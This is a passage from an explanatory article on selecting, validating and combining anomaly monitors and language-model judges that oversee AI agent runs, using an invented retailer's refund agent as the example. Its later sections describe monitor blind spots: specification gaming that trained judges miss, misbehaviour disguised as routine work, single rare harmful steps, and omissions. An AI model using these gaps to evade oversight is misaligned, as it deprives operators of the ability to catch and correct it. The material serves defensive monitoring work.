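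Here $w_j$ is group $j$'s share of all cases, $n_j$ is the number of labels from it, and $z_{jk}$ is 1 if the $k$-th labeled case is an error and 0 if not. The fraction is the chance of picking that case at random within the group, divided by the chance the method gave it. A case that was ten times as likely to be picked as it would be at random therefore counts a tenth as much.

How much this helps depends on how well the scores predict errors. On images of handwritten digits, where the classifier was wrong about 1% of the time, the method's mean squared error with 100 labels was about a ninth that of random sampling. On credit-default data with 500 labels, it was only about 30% lower than random sampling's. The retailer would gain little if its failures were mostly late refunds that get ordinary scores. Reviewers would rarely read one, and each one they read would move the estimate a lot,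 as the single failure worth 90 does in the example.

*Needle in a Haystack* (2020) extends this kind of weighted sampling to F1 scores and precision-recall curves, so an operator could also use it to measure how well the monitors perform.

### How little five failures can show

Suppose an audit confirms five failures. The loop monitor flagged four of them and the access monitor flagged two, so their estimated recalls are 80% and 40%, which looks like a large difference.

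The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If a monitor catches four of five failures, this gives 45% to 115%, though a catch rate can't exceed 100%. If it catches all five, the interval has zero width, as if the monitor could never miss a failure. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that such intervals are too narrow for small samples. Even with 100 cases, the simulated 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson score interval or a Bayesian interval, either of which takes a few lines of code.

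The Wilson intervals are 38% to 96% for the loop monitor and 12% to 77% for the access monitor, so they overlap widely. Comparing the monitors failure by failure is also inconclusive. Suppose the loop monitor caught both of the failures that the access monitor caught, plus two more. If the monitors were equally good, a split of two to none in either direction would happen half the time. If the loop monitor missed none of the failures that the access monitor caught, it would have to catch at least six that the access monitor missed for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

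The retailer still has to pick a monitor, and the loop monitor is the better choice. The Bayesian method starts by treating every possible recall as equally likely. If we also treat the two results as independent, it gives an 88% chance that the loop monitor has the higher recall. That leaves about a one-in-eight chance that this choice is wrong, even if future failures resemble these five.

Reviewers can also estimate an upper limit on the failure rate when they find no failures. If a share $p$ of runs are failures, the chance that $n$ random runs are all good is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so after reading $n$ random runs and finding no failures, the retailer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about $3/n$. With 100 runs, the limit is 3%, which still allows 300 failures a day. To show that fewer than one run in 10,000 fails, reviewers would have to read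 about 30,000 random runs without finding a failure, which would take 7,000 hours.

### Reordering the list after each answer

The same calculation shows how reviewing the top of a ranking can reduce the number of labels needed. *Effectiveness of Tree-based Ensembles for Anomaly Discovery* (Das, Islam and colleagues, 2019) uses it to work out how many labels a reviewer needs to find at least one anomaly. If each case has probability $p$ of being an anomaly, $\ln(1/\delta)/p$ labels are enough to find one with probability $1-\delta$. At a base rate of 1%, a reviewer needs to label about 300 random runs for a 95% chance of finding a failure. If a quarter of the top-ranked runs are failures, labeling about 12 of them gives the same chance.

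Their method, a form of active learning, also improves the ranking as the labels come in. A case's score is a weighted sum of the scores from many detectors, which start with equal weights. The method then repeats three steps:

1. It shows the reviewer the highest-scoring case without a label.
2. The reviewer marks the case as anomalous or normal.
3. The method adjusts the weights so that known anomalies score above a cut-off and known normal cases below it, without moving too far from equal weights. This restraint weakens as the number of labels grows.

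Suppose the retailer averages the scores from the loop monitor, the access monitor and text distance. A harmless conversation in Portuguese scores 0, 0 and 6, which averages 2.0. A run in which the agent opened a neighbour's order scores 0, 4 and 1, which averages 1.7, so the reviewer sees the Portuguese conversation first and marks it as normal. If the weights then change from a third each to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the Portuguese conversation's score falls to 1.2 and the other run's rises to 1.8. Runs like the one that opened the neighbour's order would then rank above similar Portuguese conversations.

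Das and colleagues applied this to isolation forests, which divide the data into thousands of regions. They treated each region as a separate detector, an approach introduced in *Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection* (2017). On ten datasets, reviewers using this method generally found more anomalies than they would have by reading down the original ranking. The largest gain was 250%, on thyroid data. Most of the benefit came early in the review. A retailer with three monitors has far fewer weights to adjust, so it could probably learn them from fewer labels, but it would also have less room for improvement.

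In their tests on yeast proteins, one class of anomalies consisted of a small cluster and some cases scattered among the normal data. The method found the cluster quickly but then fell behind the original ranking. Das and colleagues explain that correctly marking a case as normal also lowers the scores of nearby anomalies. Each time the retailer's reviewers approve a proper refund, they could likewise push similar late refunds further down the list.

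The order in which reviewers read cases also affects what they find, because feedback gives priority to the kinds of failure they have already confirmed. Das and colleagues partly address this by choosing three cases at a time from the top ten, from regions that overlap as little as possible. On most datasets, reviewers saw more kinds of case this way and found about as many anomalies.

Active learning may need only a few failures to start. *AnomalyMatch* (2025) describes a system for finding rare objects in images. Its tests began with one, five or ten labeled anomalies among 100, 500 or 1,000 labeled images, and the AUROC varied by less than 0.03. Labels collected by active learning come mostly from the top of the ranking, so an operator shouldn't use them to estimate the base rate. The retailer should keep its random sample separate from these labels.

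### How many labels are enough to choose

In the comparison across 308 time series, choosing the detector that had done best on labeled series from the same domain was hard to beat, but it required hundreds of labeled series. Soenen, Van Wolputte and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Hyperparameter Tuning on the Comparative Evaluation*, used much smaller labeled sets to choose settings for six detectors on 16 tables of data, then measured AUROC on other cases from the same tables.

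On average, about 100 labeled cases were enough to beat the default settings. Four detectors, including isolation forest and local outlier factor, needed only about 50 to match the best fixed settings for the whole collection. These four improved on their defaults by 1.9% to 6.4%, roughly half the gain that perfect settings would have given them.

The other two detectors, a one-class support vector machine (which draws a boundary around the normal data) and a cluster-based version of the local outlier factor, needed about 250 labels. With fewer, tuning made them worse on average than their default settings. Their AUROC on the labeled set differed from their AUROC on other cases by an average of 0.16 and 0.11, compared with 0.03 to 0.08 for the other four. A few labels can therefore make a monitor with many sensitive settings look much better than it is. The retailer might prefer step count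 to a complicated monitor that is only slightly ahead on a small sample.

Soenen and colleagues also give a minimum size for the labeled set. If it has $V$ cases and a share $\gamma$ are anomalies, the AUROC of a detector that guesses at random has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of about

$$\frac{V+1}{12\,\gamma(1-\gamma)\,V^2}.$$

One criterion requires a set of runs large enough that guessing would match the monitor's AUROC at most 5% of the time. For a monitor with an AUROC of 0.7, this takes about 120 runs if 5% are failures and about 570 if 1% are. Both sets contain about six failures, so the number of failures matters rather than the number of runs.

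This minimum is only enough to distinguish a monitor from random guessing. With six failures, the AUROC of a random detector has a standard deviation of about 0.12, so a difference of 0.1 between two monitors could easily be due to chance.

In the experiments, every labeled set was also guaranteed to contain at least one anomaly and about the right share of them. An operator can't guarantee this, because at a base rate of 1%, 100 random runs have a 37% chance of containing no failures. Labels can even do harm when they include very few anomalies. *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors* (2020) reports that many methods did significantly worse when their settings were chosen using a handful of labeled anomalies than when they were chosen using only normal data.

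More recent methods need fewer labels because they ask about the cases that best separate the candidates. Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *All models are wrong, some are useful* to find the best of many pretrained classifiers with up to 94% fewer labels than the strongest alternative they tested.

*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) goes further by using agreement between the candidates. Its method, CODA, starts with the classifiers' combined predictions and estimates which mistakes each one tends to make. It then selects the example whose label should most reduce the uncertainty about which classifier is best. On more than half of 26 tasks, it found a classifier within 1% of the best accuracy after fewer than 25 labels.

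The 25-label result may not carry over to rare failures, because CODA chooses by accuracy, and at a base rate of 1%, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate. Kay and colleagues saw something similar on a language task with unbalanced categories, where CODA chose a classifier that gave every case the same answer. Over the first 100 labels, CODA's total loss compared with the best classifier was about six times that of random sampling. It did well on some other unbalanced tasks, so imbalance alone doesn't explain the problem. The retailer would need a version that selects for recall at a fixed number of alarms, and should group near-identical monitors first so that three length monitors don't dominate the starting consensus.

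### Showing confirmed failures to a judge

Confirmed failures can also improve a monitor directly. Hodoscope's developers added six examples of cheating they had found with the tool, most with a short comment, to the prompt of a language-model judge. The original prompt already told the judge to look for cheating and said that changing tests was never acceptable.

The examples helped weaker judges on ImpossibleBench. GPT-4o-mini's AUROC rose from 0.619 to 0.684 and GPT-4.1's from 0.679 to 0.712. But the AUROC of GPT-5.4-mini, the strongest judge in the test, fell from 0.967 to 0.926, and its recall at a 5% false-alarm rate fell from 86% to 58%. The developers suggest that the examples may have made it focus on particular tricks.

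The retailer should therefore treat the judge with examples as a new candidate monitor and compare it with the old one. If it has ten confirmed failures, it could put three in the prompt and test both versions on the other seven. Testing on the three from the prompt would mostly show that the judge can match a run to a copy in its prompt.

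## Catching misbehaviour of a new kind

A judge that sees examples of known cheating may focus on those tricks, and other ways of choosing a monitor carry a similar risk. For example, a retailer that compares monitors on double refunds, real or planted, learns only which one catches double refunds. Trusted runs can't show which monitor would catch a different failure, but experiments can show how much detection tends to drop when the misbehaviour is new.

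### Training a judge on known misbehaviour

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language-model judges on 1,505 examples of misbehaviour, each paired with an acceptable response to the same request. Some examples are safety violations, such as insecure code. Others show sycophancy, where a hint from the user makes a model abandon a correct answer, or specification gaming, where a model exploits a loophole to appear successful. The tasks are question answering, programming and reasoning, so most examples don't include the many tool calls typical of an agent run.

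The judges' miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Judges that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54), and changing the prompt mostly reduced one error while increasing the other. For example, when GPT-4o-mini had to quote evidence for its verdict, its miss rate fell from 36% to 25%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 32% to 50%.

Yang and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on misbehaviour that is easy to collect. Training on insecure code cut its miss rate for such code from 59% to zero, with only 3% false alarms, but raised its miss rate for specification gaming in programming tasks from 49% to 86%. After training on their whole collection of 153,581 examples, the model still missed 70% of specification gaming, which they describe as unseen. Training on sycophancy lowered the miss rate almost everywhere, but only because the model now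 flagged 64% to 93% of acceptable responses.

A repeat with the larger Qwen3-8B partly explains the rise in missed gaming. Before training on insecure code, this model flagged 57% of the gaming solutions and 47% of the honest ones, so it barely separated the two. Afterwards it flagged 10% of the gaming solutions and 1% of the honest ones. The training seems to have made the judge flag little except insecure code, so some of the extra misses come from a higher threshold for flagging. Lowering the threshold might recover some of them, but an operator who had never seen gaming would have no reason to do so.

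### How labeled failures can hide others

Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, found a similar problem in detectors for images, satellite measurements and radio signals. They trained each detector once on normal data alone and once with labeled anomalies of a single type added. They compared the two versions' recall on every type of anomaly, with both thresholds set for the same false-alarm rate.

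The effect depended on how closely the labeled anomalies resembled normal data. In one test on misuse of the mobile-phone spectrum, Ye and colleagues labeled a type of anomaly that was very similar to normal data. Recall on that type and a related one rose from almost zero to over 93%, but recall on two other types dropped by over 50%. When they instead labeled a type that was clearly different from normal data, recall on the other types hardly changed. Labeling two types didn't fully solve the problem. With ordinary tops as the normal class and both shirts and trainers as labeled anomalies, a detector got better at detecting most other clothing but worse at detecting trousers.

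For the retailer, late refunds are the riskier kind of label because they look like proper refunds. A monitor trained on them might rely on dates and give less weight to whose order the agent opened. *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) shows a simple version of this with coloured digits. A classifier whose only training anomalies were blue learned to detect blue and failed on cyan and yellow digits.

*Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou et al., 2025) explains how this happens and proposes a remedy. Let $h(x)$ be the density of normal cases at $x$ and $g(x)$ the density of known anomalies. A classifier trained on both treats $x$ as normal when $h(x)/g(x)$ is high. Suppose all the known patients with a disease have high blood pressure. Very low blood pressure is rare in healthy people, with a density of, say, 0.01, but even rarer in the known patients, at 0.0001.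 The ratio is 100, so the classifier labels very low blood pressure as normal with high confidence.

The remedy is to add random artificial anomalies, spread evenly over all possible values, to the training data. If a share $w$ of the training anomalies are real, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{h(x)}{w\,g(x) + (1-w)}.$$

With $w = 0.5$, the ratio for very low blood pressure falls from 100 to 0.02, and the classifier now flags it.

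In tests on medical, network, image and text data, this remedy improved a standard classifier on 19 of 24 types of anomaly that were absent from training. On network traffic, average precision for denial-of-service attacks rose from 0.345, which is worse than guessing (0.431), to 0.793. Results were mixed for two other methods, including Deep SAD, one of the detectors in which Ye and colleagues had found the bias. The remedy is also harder to apply to agents, because a random vector may not correspond to any run an agent could produce, whereas a random point in a table is still a possible row.

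### Hiding one failure type at a time

An operator with several known types of failure can check how well its own way of choosing monitors copes with a new one. This is a leave-one-type-out test:

1. Remove all failures of one type from the labeled set.
2. Choose a monitor using the remaining types, and set its threshold from trusted runs.
3. Measure its recall on the hidden type.
4. Repeat the process for each type.

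Suppose the retailer has three candidate monitors. The first scores how surprising the order of tool calls is. The second uses text distance. The third counts how many of a run's numbers, such as its step count and the days since delivery, fall outside their usual ranges. The table gives invented recalls, with every threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate.

| Monitor | Double refund | Leaked address | Wrong order cancelled | Late refund | Average | Worst |
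|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call order | 90% | 80% | 60% | 5% | 59% | 5% |
| Text distance | 20% | 40% | 90% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Usual ranges | 55% | 35% | 35% | 70% | 49% | 35% |

Call order has the best average, and usual ranges has the best worst case. If the retailer always picks the monitor with the best average on the three visible types, the test gives these results:

| Hidden type | Monitor chosen | Recall on hidden type | Best available |
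|---|---|---|---|
| Double refund | Call order | 90% | 90% |
| Leaked address | Usual ranges | 35% | 80% |
| Wrong order cancelled | Call order | 60% | 90% |
| Late refund | Call order | 5% | 70% |

The average recall on hidden types is 48%, well below the 59% that call order appears to achieve when all four types are visible. Picking the monitor with the highest worst-case recall doesn't avoid the problem. When late refunds are hidden, call order also has the highest worst-case recall, at 60%, because the one type it misses is the one the retailer can't see.

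We can run a small version of this test on real judges using Yang and colleagues' figures. The table shows recall minus false-alarm rate for four of them, so a judge that flags everything would score 0.

| Judge | Safety violations | Sycophancy | Specification gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
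| Qwen3-14B | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.15 |

Whichever type of misbehaviour is hidden, Gemini-2.5-Flash has the best average on the other two. It is also the best judge of the hidden type when that type is safety violations or sycophancy, but it ranks third when the type is specification gaming. It scores 0.24 on gaming, against 0.32 for the best judge. The gap is modest partly because none of the four judges detects gaming well.

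In *The Selection Rule Decides the Winner*, Hossain, Fuad and colleagues (2026) ran a harsher test, with only one type of anomaly labeled and the others hidden. They used 30 labeled anomalies of that type to choose which saved version of a graph detector to keep. On a graph of products that people buy together, the chosen version's AUROC was 0.079 below the best version's across all anomalies, and the gap was 0.178 for the hidden types alone. The gap was also wider for hidden types on four other graphs, by 0.005 to 0.027.

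Some of each gap is luck, because Hossain and colleagues used the test labels to pick the best version. The anomalies in these five graphs were just small categories of products, authors or research papers, relabeled as anomalies. The study includes three graphs with real fraud, but each contains only one type of fraud, so none can be used to test detection of a new type.

For the test to be useful, the retailer would have to remove the hidden type completely from training data, from the examples in judges' prompts and from any labels it uses to tune settings. The people who designed the monitors would still know about it, though. Someone who had never heard of a late refund might not have included days since delivery among the usual ranges. The types also need to be different from each other, since hiding refunds issued three times while keeping those issued twice would make the test too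 easy. And with four types, the retailer has only four examples of a new failure, however many runs it has labeled.

### Settings fixed before the search

Particle physicists have to design their anomaly detectors before they know what a new particle would look like. Abreu de Souza, Barros and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to New Physics Phenomena in Anomaly Detection*, studied settings that cannot be tuned without examples of the signal, such as the number of trees in an isolation forest or how much an autoencoder compresses its input. They trained four kinds of detector on simulated ordinary collisions and tested them on six possible signals.

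These settings hardly affected AUROC. Autoencoders with less compression rebuilt ordinary collisions more accurately but weren't consistently better at detecting signals. Abreu de Souza and colleagues also tested whether a whole sample contained anything new. They compared the anomaly scores of a sample containing a weak signal with those of ordinary collisions, then shuffled the two samples together many times to see how often chance alone produced an equally large difference. The p-values from this test varied considerably with the settings, and no setting was best overall.

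Some of this variation may be chance, because p-values fluctuate widely when a detector can't pick up the signal, and each result is the median of only ten trained detectors. Differences between signals were clearer. With one autoencoder design, the p-value fell steadily as one signal grew stronger, but another signal remained undetectable even at the highest strengths. A different neural network was generally more sensitive to heavy quarks.

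Agent monitors have settings like these too, such as how many earlier tools Dang's firewall tracks. An operator who had seen only ordinary task failures might have set that number too low to stop the attacks. Abreu de Souza and colleagues suggest combining detectors with different settings instead of relying on one.

### Keeping several dissimilar monitors

The retailer could run call order and usual ranges together and raise an alarm when either score is high. At the original thresholds, the pair would catch at least 60% of every type in the table, but could raise false alarms on up to 10% of good runs. To guarantee a limit of 5%, the retailer could set each monitor's false-alarm limit to 2.5%. If this reduced each monitor's recall by a quarter, the pair would still catch at least 45% of every type. Its average recall would be at least 56%, slightly below call order's 59%, but its worst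 case would be much better.

Adding monitors usually increases the number of false alarms. Suppose three monitors each flag 5% of good runs, and 1% of the retailer's 10,000 daily runs are failures. The monitors would raise 495 false alarms a day if they all flagged the same good runs and 1,485 if they never overlapped. Dissimilar monitors will usually be closer to the higher figure because they flag different good runs.

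Separate thresholds also require more trusted runs. Dividing a 1% limit equally among three monitors takes 299 trusted runs, compared with 99 for one monitor. The retailer can avoid this by combining the three monitors into one. It would put their scores on a common scale and use the highest as the run's overall score. It would then set one threshold from the overall scores of 99 trusted runs that it didn't use for the scaling.

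Evidence on whether dissimilar monitors catch more is mixed. In Dubey's test, about a third of the planted failures triggered only one of the two detectors, so running both would have caught more than either alone. But Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, found that disagreement between monitors is a poor reason to combine them. Jha had 24 language models from nine families look for deliberate flaws in short programs. Good monitors tended to agree because they found the same flaws, while weak ones disagreed mostly because they made different mistakes. The level of agreement between two monitors barely predicted whether averaging their scores would beat the better of the two (a correlation of 0.05).

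Jha also chose groups of three monitors on one set of programs and tested them on another. Jha scored them with a version of AUROC limited to false-alarm rates up to 10% and scaled so that guessing gives 0.05. The best single monitor scored 0.733, groups chosen for individual skill scored 0.723, and groups chosen purely for disagreement scored 0.068. Combining monitors from different model families didn't measurably help either.

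These results argue against adding weak monitors for variety, but they don't settle the retailer's question. All the programs had the same general kind of flaw, so the results can't show whether a second monitor would help with a different kind of failure. Jha also averaged the scores, which can hide an alarm that only one monitor raises. The retailer could sensibly add a monitor only if it catches at least one known or planted type of misbehaviour much more often than the others do. Text distance would qualify because it catches 90% of wrongly cancelled orders, but a second length monitor probably wouldn't.

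### What anomaly monitors miss

Any group of monitors that only measure how unusual a run is would miss some misbehaviour. The simplest case is misbehaviour common enough to look normal. In the earlier example of average surprise, an immediate refund contributed 4.1 bits because it was rare. If the agent had skipped the returns policy in 40 of the 100 past cases, the same refund would contribute only 1.4 bits. Comparing recent runs with those from launch wouldn't reveal the problem either if the agent had skipped the policy this often from the start.

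A single rare event is hard to catch for a different reason. Suppose the agent emails a customer list to a stranger in one step of a 50-step run. If that step has a surprise of 8 bits and the others average 1, the run's average is 1.14, which could easily fall within the normal range. Scoring each run by its highest step would make the email stand out, but many harmless one-off events would stand out too. If the run ranked 150th on a day when reviewers had time for only 68, nobody would read it. Methods that look for a group of similar actions, or for a change in how often something happens, get almost no evidence from a single event.

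An agent, or someone manipulating it, may also make misbehaviour look like routine work. A monitor that flags only departures from routine will then give that misbehaviour a low anomaly score.

Omissions can be just as hard to see. Suppose the agent looks up an order, reads the policy, tells the customer that the refund is on its way and ends the conversation without issuing it. Each step it took is ordinary, and the run may look much like one in which a customer only asked how refunds work. Checking whether the task succeeded won't find every omission either, because anomalies don't always make the task fail immediately, as Liu and colleagues point out. For example, an agent that skips an identity check but refunds the right customer leaves the order database correct. If the retailer chooses trusted runs by checking only the database, it will include that run in its reference for normal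 behaviour. Rules that require an identity check before every refund and a refund call for every promised refund would catch both omissions without an anomaly score, but the retailer has to think of each omission before it can write the rule.
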